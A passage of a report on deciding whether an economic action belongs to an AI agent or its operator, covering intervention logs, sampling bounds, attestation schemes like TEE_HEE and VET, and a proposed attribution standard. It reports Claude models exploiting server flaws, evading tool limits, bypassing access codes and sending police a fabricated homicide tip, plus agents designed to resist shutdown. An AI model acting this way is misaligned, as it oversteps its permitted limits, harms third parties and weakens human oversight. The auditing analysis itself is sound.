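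Instructions can also leave an agent very little to decide. An agent told to buy a named token at a set price on a set day shows no initiative by doing so. "Answer comments on your code" leaves nearly everything open, while "Mention our token whenever you can" specifies the subject of the posts but not their wording. The rerun test measures how much of the action the instructions had already determined by checking how often the same instructions lead to the same action.

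Configuration therefore shouldn't change the findings for the trigger, the drafting or the approval, because those concern what happened during the run, but it limits what anyone can claim about the goal. The account in the opening example wrote its own advertisements but did not decide to advertise. When money is involved, deciding whose action it was requires a separate rule for configured goals.

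Someone can act autonomously while others share the blame. If a manager tells a hot-tempered employee never to back down and then stops reading her reports, he shares the blame for what she does next, even if she acts alone.

An agent that rewrites its own instructions has no real counterpart among employees. If a model added "Don't stand down" to MJ Rathbun's file after reading Moltbook, the operator contributed by allowing such edits and not checking them. The configuration entry would then be "both", with the date of the edit if it is still available.

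## Measuring intervention from logs, code and permissions

Nobody can complete MJ Rathbun's record sheet because the operator deleted the server. An operator who keeps all the records and hands them over can answer most of its questions, and an investigator can then calculate intervention rates and judge how far to trust them.

### What to ask the operator for

The request should cover every way a person could have influenced the agent. For the invented account with 1,000 posts, it would include the following:

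| Record | What a gap could hide | Where to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt, including standing instructions | The operator told the agent what to post | The company that serves the model |
| All drafts, including discarded ones | The operator chose from a large set | The number of model calls on the bill |
| Edits, with the text before and after | The operator rewrote the post | The model's output, next to the published post |
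| Approvals and refusals, with times | Someone turned down seven payments and accepted the eighth | The wallet app's history |
| Configuration changes, with dates | The operator added an instruction for an hour, then removed it | Stored model calls, which include the instructions |
| Credentials, with every log-in | The operator posted by hand | The social network's log-in history |
| Restarts and restored backups | The operator reran the agent until it gave the desired answer | The hosting company's records |

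Restarts are easy to overlook. Suppose the agent declines to promote a token. The operator stops it, restores yesterday's memory and starts it again, and on the fifth run it agrees. The log of the fifth run contains no human message and no rejected draft, but the operator has chosen one run out of five, which is up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of selection.

The bill for model calls can show that outputs are missing. If the operator hands over 1,000 model outputs for the 1,000 posts but the bill lists 8,000 calls, 7,000 outputs are missing. They could be rejected drafts or come from runs in which the agent decided not to post. An auditor would need to read them to find out.

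Ordinary logging software records only some of an operator's interventions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes the logs of AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, which list each run's input, output, time and cost. These logs would include a prompt that the operator typed into the agent, but not an edit made in another program or a post typed directly into X.

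To find such gaps, the investigator should start from the public feed and look for the model output behind each post. A post with no matching output probably came from a person or a script, unless the log is incomplete. Even a log that looks complete may be false, because an operator can edit it undetected unless the system is built to reveal tampering.

### What a clean sample proves

Checking every action takes too long for most agents, so investigators check a sample. Suppose they draw 100 of the 1,000 posts at random and find no human intervention in any of them. The true rate could still be above zero. If people intervened in a share p of all actions, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

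p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. A hundred clean posts are therefore consistent with an intervention rate as high as 3%, or about 30 of the 1,000. An operator would need about 3,000 clean actions to support a claim that people intervene in fewer than one in 1,000.

The bound rises if the sample contains any interventions:

| Actions checked | None found | One found | Five found |
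|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

These figures assume that the investigator draws the actions at random from a complete list. If the operator picks them, or they all come from one quiet week, the bound doesn't apply to the rest of the record. For payments, the blockchain provides a list that the operator can't shorten. For posts, the public feed provides a list that is complete except for deleted posts.

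Missing logs weaken the result quickly. If all 100 sampled posts are clean, the upper bound on the intervention rate is 3%. If only 90 are clean and the other 10 have no log, the cautious course is to count those 10 as interventions, which raises the bound to about 16%. Imperfect checking matters less. If the reviewer notices only 80% of interventions, the upper bound for 100 clean posts is 3.7%.

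### Weighting actions by value

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments worth $100,000 in total. It makes 990 of them alone, at about $5 each. The other 10 need the operator's consent and average $9,500. The agent is 99% autonomous by number of payments but only about 5% autonomous by value, because it moved about $5,000 of the $100,000 alone.

Approval rules tend to produce this pattern because designers require consent where mistakes would do the most damage. Kolluri and colleagues point out that GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, can read data without the user's approval but needs it for other tool calls. Their measure, human-in-the-loop load, counts every approval equally, so approving a $5 payment adds as much as approving a $9,500 one.

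A random sample of payments can miss the large ones. In the example, a sample of 100 has a 35% chance of including none of the ten payments that needed consent. The investigator would then report an intervention rate of at most 3%, which is correct as a share of the number of payments, but would not learn that a person controlled 95% of the money.

The simplest remedy is to check every large payment and sample only the small ones. Auditors also sample dollars instead of payments, which makes a $9,500 payment 1,900 times as likely to come up as a $5 one. If 100 randomly chosen dollars all moved without human intervention, people controlled at most about 3% of the money.

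Posts have no price, but some matter far more than others. Truth Terminal endorsed GOAT 12 minutes after Ayrey asked for the account's view. His question would barely change an intervention rate that counted all the account's posts equally. Researchers should therefore individually check the posts that moved a price or made the news, whether or not they are in the sample.

### Real approval and routine consent

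The rejection rate and the time spent on each request help to show whether the operator who consented to the ten large payments was making decisions or rubber-stamping. Here are two invented operators who each received 200 payment requests of about 60 words:

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 0 | 14 |
| Median time on payments under $20 | 2 seconds | 6 seconds |
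| Median time on payments over $1,000 | 2 seconds | 95 seconds |

Most adults need about 15 seconds to read 60 words, so the first operator was probably approving requests without reading them. The second operator skimmed small requests, spent longer on large ones and refused 7% overall, as expected of someone making decisions.

Neither figure is conclusive. A careful operator with a very reliable agent may have nothing to refuse. An hour's delay may mean the operator was at lunch, and an instant reply may come from someone who had already read the invoice in an email.

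A direct test is to plant requests that any attentive person would refuse, such as a bill from an unknown supplier for twice the usual amount, while blocking the payments behind them. The approver has to agree to such tests in general but shouldn't know when they will happen. If an approver accepts all ten planted requests, the 95% upper bound on the share of such requests that this person would catch is 26%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 30%, because it is less accurate for small samples.)

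Software can also continue without a person's answer, even when its settings appear to require one. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask a person for input after every step. But if the developer has also set an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay without hearing from anyone. An investigator who saw only the first setting could wrongly conclude that a person had supervised every step.

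### Measuring autonomy by reading code

Cihon and colleagues proposed using such settings to measure autonomy without running the agent. They score an application's code at one of three levels on each of five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its parts interact, when it consults a person and how well people can monitor it. For consultation, an agent that always asks a person has the lowest autonomy, one that asks only about when to stop is in the middle, and one that never asks has the highest.

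Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. They placed seven at the highest level for consultation, and eight at the highest level for actions because those eight could run any code. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 overall and 0.65 for consultation. It was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add tools from outside AutoGen. In this small sample, people reading the code could judge fairly consistently whether it asks a person for input.

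A single score doesn't always show what the person does. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in the same terms. Each has one component that involves a person, while the components that do the work run alone. Yet they score Dream Team as never consulting a person and GraphRAG as always doing so. The person may be the main source of input in one and only a fallback in the other, but readers can't tell this from the scores.

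Code inspection is most useful for testing what an agent could do. If every route to the "post" command in its code passes through an approval screen, the program cannot post without approval. The absence of an approval screen is much weaker evidence of autonomy, because the operator can still pick the drafts, change the instructions or log in to X and write posts by hand. The investigator also needs evidence that the operator ran this version of the code with these settings.

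### How people supervise agents in ordinary use

Companies that serve models can measure human involvement across far more agents than an investigator could inspect. In a February 2026 study of agents in use, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls by its business customers' agents, but it had no reliable way to link the calls into sessions. It also analysed interactive sessions in Claude Code, its own product, where it could follow a job from start to finish.

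Anthropic estimated that 73% of the customers' calls had a human in the loop. This is an upper bound on the involvement it could see, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes detected a human wrongly, for instance when the text included a user's message that the agent was only moderating. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it detected no human. The estimate was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex work. Anthropic thinks this is partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

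These percentages count calls, so they have the same weakness as counting payments. An agent that edits 500 files in one job counts as much as 500 agents that each make a single booking. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Whether people checked all of those or none would change the overall figure by less than one percentage point.

The study also rated the autonomy of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10. Calls that traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7, among the highest scores. Claude inferred these ratings from the surrounding text, including the customer's instructions. A customer who writes "you are a fully autonomous trader" there might therefore get a higher rating without changing who approves the trades.

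The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds from when Claude started work to when it stopped. The longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Between August and December, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Models have improved a good deal since then, so these times probably understate how long agents now work alone.

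Interruptions had several causes, which a count alone would not show. In a sample of 500,000, users most often stepped in to correct Claude or supply missing technical context (32%), but in 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Logs should record these questions separately from interruptions, because the agent requested the human input.

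A newer Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. Users in the study spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could read every request carefully at that level of use, so measures of approval quality become more important.

### Alpha Arena's trades with real money

Programming agents work mostly on tasks that people can test and undo. Mistakes were harder to undo in Alpha Arena, an experiment in which language models traded real money on Hyperliquid, a blockchain-based cryptocurrency exchange. According to Yu and colleagues, the money belonged to the organisers and stood at $42,400 at the end of November 2025. The wallet addresses were public, so anyone could follow the trades.

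Alpha Arena's organisers had less reason to exaggerate than those of most similar projects. Of the three projects in Yu and colleagues' sample that actively traded pooled money, only Alpha Arena was not funded by selling a token. Its organisers could still gain attention by claiming that the models traded alone, and Yu and colleagues could not verify that claim.

To settle that, an investigator would need the full prompt, the model's complete output and the time for every call, including calls that led to no trade. Those were the great majority in DX Terminal Pro, a later contest.

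People also made important choices before any model traded. The organisers supplied the money and chose the models and the exchange. The developers of any program that trades through a language model must also decide in advance what instructions and market data the model gets, when to call it and which orders it may place.

Yu and colleagues cite research by Qian and others in which the design of the trading system, such as its tools and memory, affected profits more than the choice of language model did. If one model earns more than another under the same setup, the setup may still explain much of its profit, and a different prompt or schedule might change which model earns more.

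Even a complete log would leave some questions about the trading unanswered. In their review of AI investing, Zhu and Cai accept an audited record of live trading as evidence of the orders, prices, costs and controls for the amount of money and the period it covers. Such a record doesn't show what caused the profits, whether they will last or whether the method would work with more money. On the record sheet, Alpha Arena's funding and configuration would be marked "person", and its execution would stay "unknown" until the organisers' signing records are available.

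### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic runs both the model and the test program when it evaluates Claude, so it can keep nearly all the records an investigator would request. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) uses these records to describe unintended actions Claude took on real websites. In some cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a fee or access code to reach data. In others, it submitted a sensitive form, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool.

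In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July. Anthropic had told the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, so people set the general goal and the model chose the specific one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description.

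Nobody at Anthropic approved the tip, because nobody there knew about it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Even a complete log therefore doesn't amount to supervision unless somebody reads it.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, and that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The police's finding confirms that the tip arrived, but outsiders depend on Anthropic to know whether a model wrote it and what instructions the model had.

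Complete records also let researchers rerun an agent under changed conditions. In September Anthropic reported on earlier incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during security tests. Its researchers edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, then ran the model on it again. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it recognised that real harm had become more likely. Anthropic published the transcript so others could build on the analysis.

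Those incidents also show why an investigator should ask for network settings along with the prompts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. An investigator with only the prompts would have no evidence that the instructions were wrong.

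The October report doesn't include enough information to calculate how often Claude does such things. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. The 481 million transcripts in The Next Web's title come from the search for the earlier security incidents. Even there, dividing incidents by transcripts would give a reliable rate only if the search found nearly every incident, and a search that large has to rely mostly on software, which may miss some.

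Most of the October cases also lack a second source. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. The exceptions are the police, who issued their own statement, and da.gd, a link-shortening service whose operator had contacted Anthropic.

The admissions are embarrassing for Anthropic, so the events very probably happened. Its view that the events had "minimal real-world impact" favours the company and deserves more scrutiny. The tip never reached a detective, which supports that view, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic was still searching a much larger set of transcripts when it published the report, so its list of cases may grow.

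## Proving cryptographically that an output came from the agent

Outsiders had to trust Anthropic's claim that a model wrote the false police tip, and they have less reason to trust an unknown operator. An agent's host can swap the model for a cheaper one, change the prices the agent reads, or type a post in the agent's name, and then rewrite the log to match. Some newer techniques use attestation by a processor or a third party to make such tampering detectable or to lock the host out.

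### How TEE_HEE took over an X account

Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain firm Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE on 29 October 2024. The agent posted on X every 30 minutes, and its makers wanted to prove that no person could post in its name. Nous Research wrote that, by contrast, a person had to copy and paste Truth Terminal's posts.

TEE_HEE ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is a sealed area of a processor. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that phones use such hardware to protect fingerprint checks and cryptographic keys. A program inside can keep secrets from the machine's owner, and the processor can issue a signed certificate that identifies the program. Checking that certificate from another computer is called remote attestation.

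The agent's Ethereum wallet was the easy part. The program generated a private key inside the enclave and never sent it out. The X account was harder, because people had created it and knew the password. The handover went as follows:

1. The developers gave the program the login for an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts with no recovery options. The program checked that none were set and changed the password to one it had generated in the enclave.
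2. It logged in to X through a browser that it controlled, and changed that password in the same way.
3. It made the Cock.li address the account's only contact, removed phone numbers and connected apps, and ended all existing sessions. The developers could no longer request a password reset or use an old login.
4. It obtained an access token, a code that lets software post without a browser, and started posting.

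The developers planned to regain control after seven days, when the program would print the credentials to a log they could read. They could then recover the account or pass it to another agent. They could also unplug the machine at any time. Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the project's documentation, lists a "technically irreversible" transfer of control among the requirements for true autonomy. This design didn't meet that requirement.

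The language model ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its prompts to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. The certificate would have been the same if someone at OpenRouter had typed the replies by hand.

### What outsiders could check

The check relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash. TEE_HEE's certificate contained the agent's X username, hashes of the software the machine had loaded, and a signature traceable to Intel, the processor's maker. Anyone could download the published program, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the certificate. The program requested the certificate immediately after changing the X password, so a certificate with that username showed that the takeover had happened.

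*truth of AI Agent*, by Phala, whose software ran the enclave, describes the check in detail. The file that named the program also held secret access codes, so the developers couldn't publish it. Instead, they used a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The proof showed that the hidden file had the hash in the certificate and contained the line naming the published program.

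The proof covered only that line. Such a file can also contain startup arguments and other settings, and outsiders had to trust that nothing in the hidden part changed the agent's behaviour. Phala also conceded that people could not yet rebuild the operating system from its source and get an identical file, so they had to search the finished version for back doors. In the certificate Phala decoded, two of the three registers meant to record how the operating system started are all zeros, and Phala doesn't explain why. A register is all zeros when nothing has been recorded in it.

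TEE_HEE published its wallet address in its first post, at 3:16 pm Pacific time, and at 4:45 pm somebody created a memecoin called TEE. According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), the coin's market value approached $50 million within six hours, then fell to $20 million. The agent's profile denied any connection with a token. A user on X noticed that the first address to send the agent money had also bought the coin early, but this doesn't show a connection, because anyone can send money to a public address.

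The attestation could help to show that the agent's program had no function for issuing a coin. It couldn't confirm the developers' denial that they had issued one, because they could have done so from another computer. Phala's claim that the attestation made it "easy to verify that no link exists" between the agent and the coin was therefore too strong. The proof of exclusive control was also short-lived, because the developers were due to have the password again from 5 November.

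### VET's malicious host

TEE_HEE's makers built a proof for one agent. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues, whose report of developers impersonating their agents is discussed above, published a general method called Verifiable Execution Traces (VET). They designed it mainly for agents that use a company's model over the internet.

Grigor and colleagues assume that the host is malicious. It may replace the model, alter inputs, invent or suppress outputs, and publish only the results it likes. They also assume that the host can't break standard cryptography and that outside services, including the model's provider, work as specified.

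Each agent has an Agent Identity Document, which lists its model and tools, the web address of each, and the method and public keys for checking each one's output. The agent's identity is a hash of this document. If the operator replaces Claude Haiku 4.5 with another model in the document, the hash changes, so anyone who compares hashes can tell.

The agent produces an execution trace, an ordered record of its outputs, tool calls and tool results. Each step has a proof. The checker verifies each proof, then checks that the steps fit together, for example that the price a tool returned is the price the model received. Grigor and colleagues show that the whole trace is reliable if the proof for every component is reliable. A host that can forge any one of these proofs can corrupt the result.

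VET accepts several kinds of proof:

| Proof | What a checker must trust | Time compared with no proof |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware that runs the model or tool | Chip maker and enclave | 1 to 1.3 times |
| Secure hardware that relays messages to a web service (a TEE proxy) | Chip maker, enclave and the service | About the same |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the computation | The cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times |
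| Notarised web session | A notary and the service | 2 to 5 times |

A zero-knowledge proof requires the least trust, because people can use it to verify that a particular model computed an output without relying on the company that ran the model. But it is far too slow for large models. Grigor and colleagues cite a proof time of about 15 seconds for LeNet-5, an image-recognition network with 61,000 adjustable numbers, while large language models have billions.

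Notarised sessions let a program's owner prove that a conversation with a website is real. An ordinary encrypted connection can't prove this because both ends hold the same secret keys, so the owner could invent a conversation afterwards and a stranger couldn't tell it from a real one. In a notarised session, the owner shares their side of the connection with a notary, and neither can complete it alone. The notary signs a cryptographic fingerprint of the conversation without seeing the text. The owner can later reveal parts of the conversation, and the signature shows that those parts are unaltered.

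A host that colluded with the notary could forge conversations. Grigor and colleagues suggest splitting the notary's role among independent organisations or running the notary in an enclave. In their tests, an enclave made 32-round sessions only about 12% slower.

### One decision by VeriTrade

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, to try this out. One decision goes through these steps:

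1. The program requests prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket, a betting site. Both requests go through a TEE proxy, which signs a record of the answers. The data is public, so it doesn't matter much if the proxy leaks it.
2. The program puts the data into a prompt and sends it to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a notarised session. Grigor and colleagues chose this method here because the request contains an access code and may contain a private prompt.
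3. The model's reply contains the trading decision, which the program extracts by a fixed rule. A hash of this rule can go in the identity document.
4. The program places the order on CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange, and publishes the trace with its proofs.

Suppose the reply was to sell some ether. A checker looks up the notary's public key in the identity document, uses it to verify the signature, and confirms that the session was with Anthropic's server. The checker then tests whether the request follows the declared format and whether applying the fixed rule to the reply gives "sell". If the host had changed "sell" to "buy", this last test would fail.

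The proof for the prices shows only where they came from. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle, a system that brings outside data to blockchain programs, can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. Likewise, a notarised session shows that Anthropic's server sent the reply, but the checker has to trust Anthropic about which model wrote it.

The trace also proves only that the agent made a decision, not who controls the wallet. If the host has the wallet's key, it can trade whenever it likes. Those trades would appear on the blockchain without a matching proof, so an investigator should start from the full list of trades.

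Hidden prompts are a bigger problem for anyone studying autonomy. VET lets an operator conceal private instructions, which makes sense for a business with a secret strategy. But if the hidden instruction is "sell ether today", the reply is still genuine even though the operator made the decision. An investigator should therefore insist on seeing the whole prompt, with only the access codes removed.

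### What the proofs cost

Grigor and colleagues timed short messages to five models, with these average delays in seconds:

| Model | No proof | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
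| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

They put the extra delay at 1% to 20% for the proxy and 15% to 80% for a first notarised message. By the 32nd message, notarising makes each one take roughly two to seven times as long as sending it directly. The delay grows because each request contains the whole conversation so far, and longer texts take longer to notarise. Fast models are slowed the most because their shorter processing time masks less of the setup.

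The slowdown is "typically under 3×", according to the abstract. That holds for first messages, but by the 32nd message only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still below 3×. Summarising the older part of the conversation would reduce the slowdown. The public notary in the tests also limited outgoing text to 4 kilobytes per session, or about 700 English words, which is too little for many agents' standing instructions. The researchers' own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes.

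Including proofs, a VeriTrade decision took 5.8 seconds on average with a notarised model call and 4.2 seconds when the model call went through a TEE proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades a few times a day.

Speed therefore doesn't explain why so few agents offered such proofs. Grigor and colleagues compared seven platforms that advertise autonomous agents and found that none made its agents fully independent of the host. Three had partial measures. ElizaOS could run in Phala's enclaves and had an experimental add-on for proving web sessions, 0G required several computers to agree on a model's output, and Olas offered a similar check as an option. Users of GAME (the Virtuals software), Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Cainam Ventures had to trust the operator. These ratings describe what each platform made possible in late 2025, but individual agents may not use the available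 protections. For example, a developer can run an ElizaOS agent on a laptop without an enclave.

### Genuine outputs under human influence

A host can influence an agent heavily without forging anything, most simply by running it repeatedly and choosing which output to publish. Suppose a trading agent recommends its operator's token in one run out of ten. If the operator runs it ten times, there is a 65% chance of at least one such recommendation, and the operator can publish that one with a valid proof and delete the rest. Choosing among ten outputs gives the operator up to 3.3 bits of influence, and the proof doesn't reveal how many times the agent ran.

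TEE_HEE's design protects better here, because the program in the enclave did the posting and its operators had no drafts to choose from. But an operator who can restart a sealed agent from an old copy of its memory may get another attempt. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, warns that without protection against rollbacks, an agent may pass attestation while working from outdated or replayed data. A counter that the host can't reset would expose the extra runs.

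The operator can just as easily withhold an output, such as a recommendation to sell when the operator wants the price to stay up. The host can also replay an old output. A genuine "buy" from Monday, presented on Thursday after bad news, would pass VET's checks, because VET does not yet prove when an output was made. Grigor and colleagues propose adding trusted timestamps, or random numbers that nobody could have known before a certain moment.

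A host can also get the answer it wants by controlling the agent's inputs. It might start the trading agent only when a price has just dropped, or feed it only the gloomy news stories. The operator of a social media agent can do this without access to the machine. Ayrey obtained the GOAT endorsement by asking Truth Terminal a question in public, and a sealed agent that read the same question could have given the same answer with a valid certificate.

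The operator can write a goal into the attested configuration itself. If the file whose hash the processor certifies contains the line "Mention our token whenever you can", attestation proves that the agent ran with that line, but the goal is still the operator's. In MJ Rathbun's case, attestation could have helped by settling which version of SOUL.md was in force on the day of the attack.

Operators may also keep the right to update the agent's program. The agent's wallet key could be held in an enclave whose rules let the operator approve new versions. Investors might check a version that cannot send money to the operator, who could later install one that can. The hash would change, but only someone who checked it again would notice. A checker needs to know who can approve updates, whether new versions inherit the key, and whether investors have time to withdraw before an update takes effect.

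Grigor and colleagues separate authenticity from autonomy for reasons like these. They achieve what they call host-independent authentication, where a checker can match an output to the declared agent without trusting the host. They describe host-independent autonomy as an aspiration. It would also require that all visible outputs be checkable and that the host have no significant covert influence through timing, suppression or other side routes. Because this standard rules out only covert influence, an agent with an openly declared order to promote a token could meet it.

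Nous Research treated attestation as a requirement for autonomy, writing that an AI without an attestation of exclusive ownership is "just a sophisticated puppet". But an agent can act without anyone's help even if it lacks an attestation, as most agents do. A ten-line script that posts random words from an enclave could also have a valid attestation, even though it decides nothing.

### Sealed keys in 2026

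By 2026, agents' wallets commonly used enclaves, mostly for security and not to prove autonomy. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* describes one example, the signing service Turnkey. In the design in MetaMask's *design server wallets*, the agent identifies itself with one key, and the enclave holds a second key that controls the money and signs only what a set policy allows. A person with a copy of the agent's key could make the same requests, so a signature shows only that the payment met the policy.

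*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes a stricter design, in which the wallet's smart contract can refuse any payment without an attestation from the approved program. Operators would find it much harder to enter a payment by hand, because it would have to go through that program. The enclave is optional in the proposal.

Spore.fun and aiPool locked people out of their agents' money completely by running the agents on Phala's network with keys that people could not reach. ChainCatcher carried a commentary that called this "complete autonomy over crypto assets", which is fair if it refers to who can sign transactions. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) goes further, describing such agents as having "no human able to reach in and stop them". It notes that an agent can now buy its own model calls with cryptocurrency, without an account. But an enclave doesn't prevent someone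 from cutting the machine's power. To survive a shutdown, an agent would need another host and a safe way to move its keys there beforehand.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes an experiment in which all 416 weights of an agent's neural network were computed from its private key. The Solana blockchain's test network checked at every step that the weights hadn't changed, and it rejected a substituted set. The agent ran for 2.36 days, with two restarts by the host. This method proves identity without special hardware, but the neural network was tiny and its weights were in effect random numbers. Suzuki also notes that the operator of the single host could still halt or seize the agent.

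*When Agents Handle Secrets* lists several ways enclaves can leak secrets, including through the timing of operations, patterns of memory use and data left in graphics chips. The worst case for attestation is that an attacker extracts the key the processor uses to sign its certificates, and can then certify programs that never ran. Grigor and colleagues warn that enclaves remain vulnerable to this. Phala's assurance that even hackers with physical access can't tamper with an agent was therefore too confident. In October 2025, a year after TEE_HEE's launch, members of Flashbots' forum were discussing another hardware attack, called TEE.fail.

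An operator who keeps the machine at home has unlimited time to attack it, so an enclave at an independent data centre is stronger evidence. TEE_HEE's certificate also recorded whether the machine's basic software was a version known to be secure, which helps against flaws known at the time but not against those discovered later.

### What a registry entry proves

A checker also has to know which agent a proof belongs to. In ERC-8004, the public register of agents, each entry is a token that points to an "agent card", a file, usually stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, abilities and addresses. Suzuki observes that the card contains the agent's declared identity but not its computation.

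QuickNode displays the card of Mr. Tee, "an AI agent with a CRT monitor for a head". The card lists a wallet and accounts on X, Telegram, Moltbook and GitHub. An investigator can use these to find records to compare, but a person could have written the whole card and could be running every account.

ERC-8004 also has registers for reviews and for outside validation, which can include zero-knowledge proofs about a model. Those entries could be strong evidence if they link to a proof that anyone can check, but a label alone is not. RNWY, a site that tracks registered agents, lists "TEE Attestation" among the trust mechanisms for one agent. That agent has two reviews, both from wallets whose behaviour the site flags, though it cautions that a flag doesn't explain the behaviour and that the agent may be uninvolved.

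Companies' internal systems have a similar gap. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. When several agents and employees share a key, the log can't show which of them used it. Better systems issue a short-lived credential to each running program, but Otsuka and colleagues warn that this authenticates "the container and not the content". The credential identifies the program that acted, but the program's instructions may have changed since the credential was issued.

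Ramil and Al Kafi (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose combining four kinds of identification: a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour over time, a cryptographic identity, and a signed delegation that ties the agent's actions to an accountable person. The delegation would help someone who lost money to an anonymous agent identify whom to pursue, but it would not show whether that person or the agent had decided on the payment.

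## Deciding whether an economic action belongs to the AI system

Someone who buys an agent's token, or cites its trades in a study, wants to know whether the system made a trade or a person made it through the system. Yu and colleagues, who could not tell who had signed the trades they studied, propose that future agents should meet a criterion they call "verifiable autonomous execution". It requires that observers can tell whether a transaction came from the agent's declared logic, a human operator or some other process outside the blockchain. Publishing a wallet address is not enough, but an agent's makers could meet the criterion with settings that outsiders can audit, signed execution traces, secure hardware, zero-knowledge proofs or standard logs that link each decision to a trade.

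None of the projects they could trace had got that far, so anyone judging a claim today also needs a way to rank weaker evidence. The criterion concerns where a transaction started, so an agent could satisfy it by obeying an order that its operator had written into the declared logic. The standard below is an original proposal, not adopted by any court or regulator, that tries to address both problems. It builds on Yu and colleagues' criterion and on Grigor and colleagues' condition for full independence from the host, which is that outsiders can check every visible output.

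### Four questions about one action

The investigator starts by naming the action and the step. "The agent trades crypto" is too broad to check. "At 9:04 on Monday the agent chose to pay this illustrator 5 USDC" names one payment and one step, the choice. Claims that the agent signed the payment, or earned the money, concern other steps and need their own evidence. The investigator then asks:

1. Did a person specify this action?
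2. Did a person select or approve it?
3. Did the system execute it with credentials it could use alone?
4. Does the system choose it again when rerun in the same context?

A person can set an agent's goal without specifying the action it takes. Under the proposed rule, the system gets credit only for what its instructions left open. If the operator wrote "buy a picture for each Monday post, up to 10 USDC", the operator decided that the agent would buy pictures, and the agent may have decided which picture, from whom and at what price. If the operator wrote "buy whatever is new in Ana's shop", the agent had little left to decide. An operator can also give instructions through a message, a memory file or a web page that the agent is sure to read.

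Close cases need a test that doesn't depend on the investigator's opinion. One option is to show the instructions and the day's inputs to several people who don't know what the agent did, and ask each which payment the instructions require, if any. If nearly all name the same payment, the person who wrote the instructions specified it.

Selection includes choosing among drafts and restarting the agent until it produces the payment someone wants. Approval means any consent the payment needed to go through, even from someone who clicked without reading. The system still played a part in either case, so it is accurate to say that the system proposed the payment and a named person approved it.

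An agent that needs a second signature or a fingerprint from a person cannot pay alone. If the operator has a copy of the agent's key, either one could have made the payment alone, and the investigator needs a signing log to tell which did.

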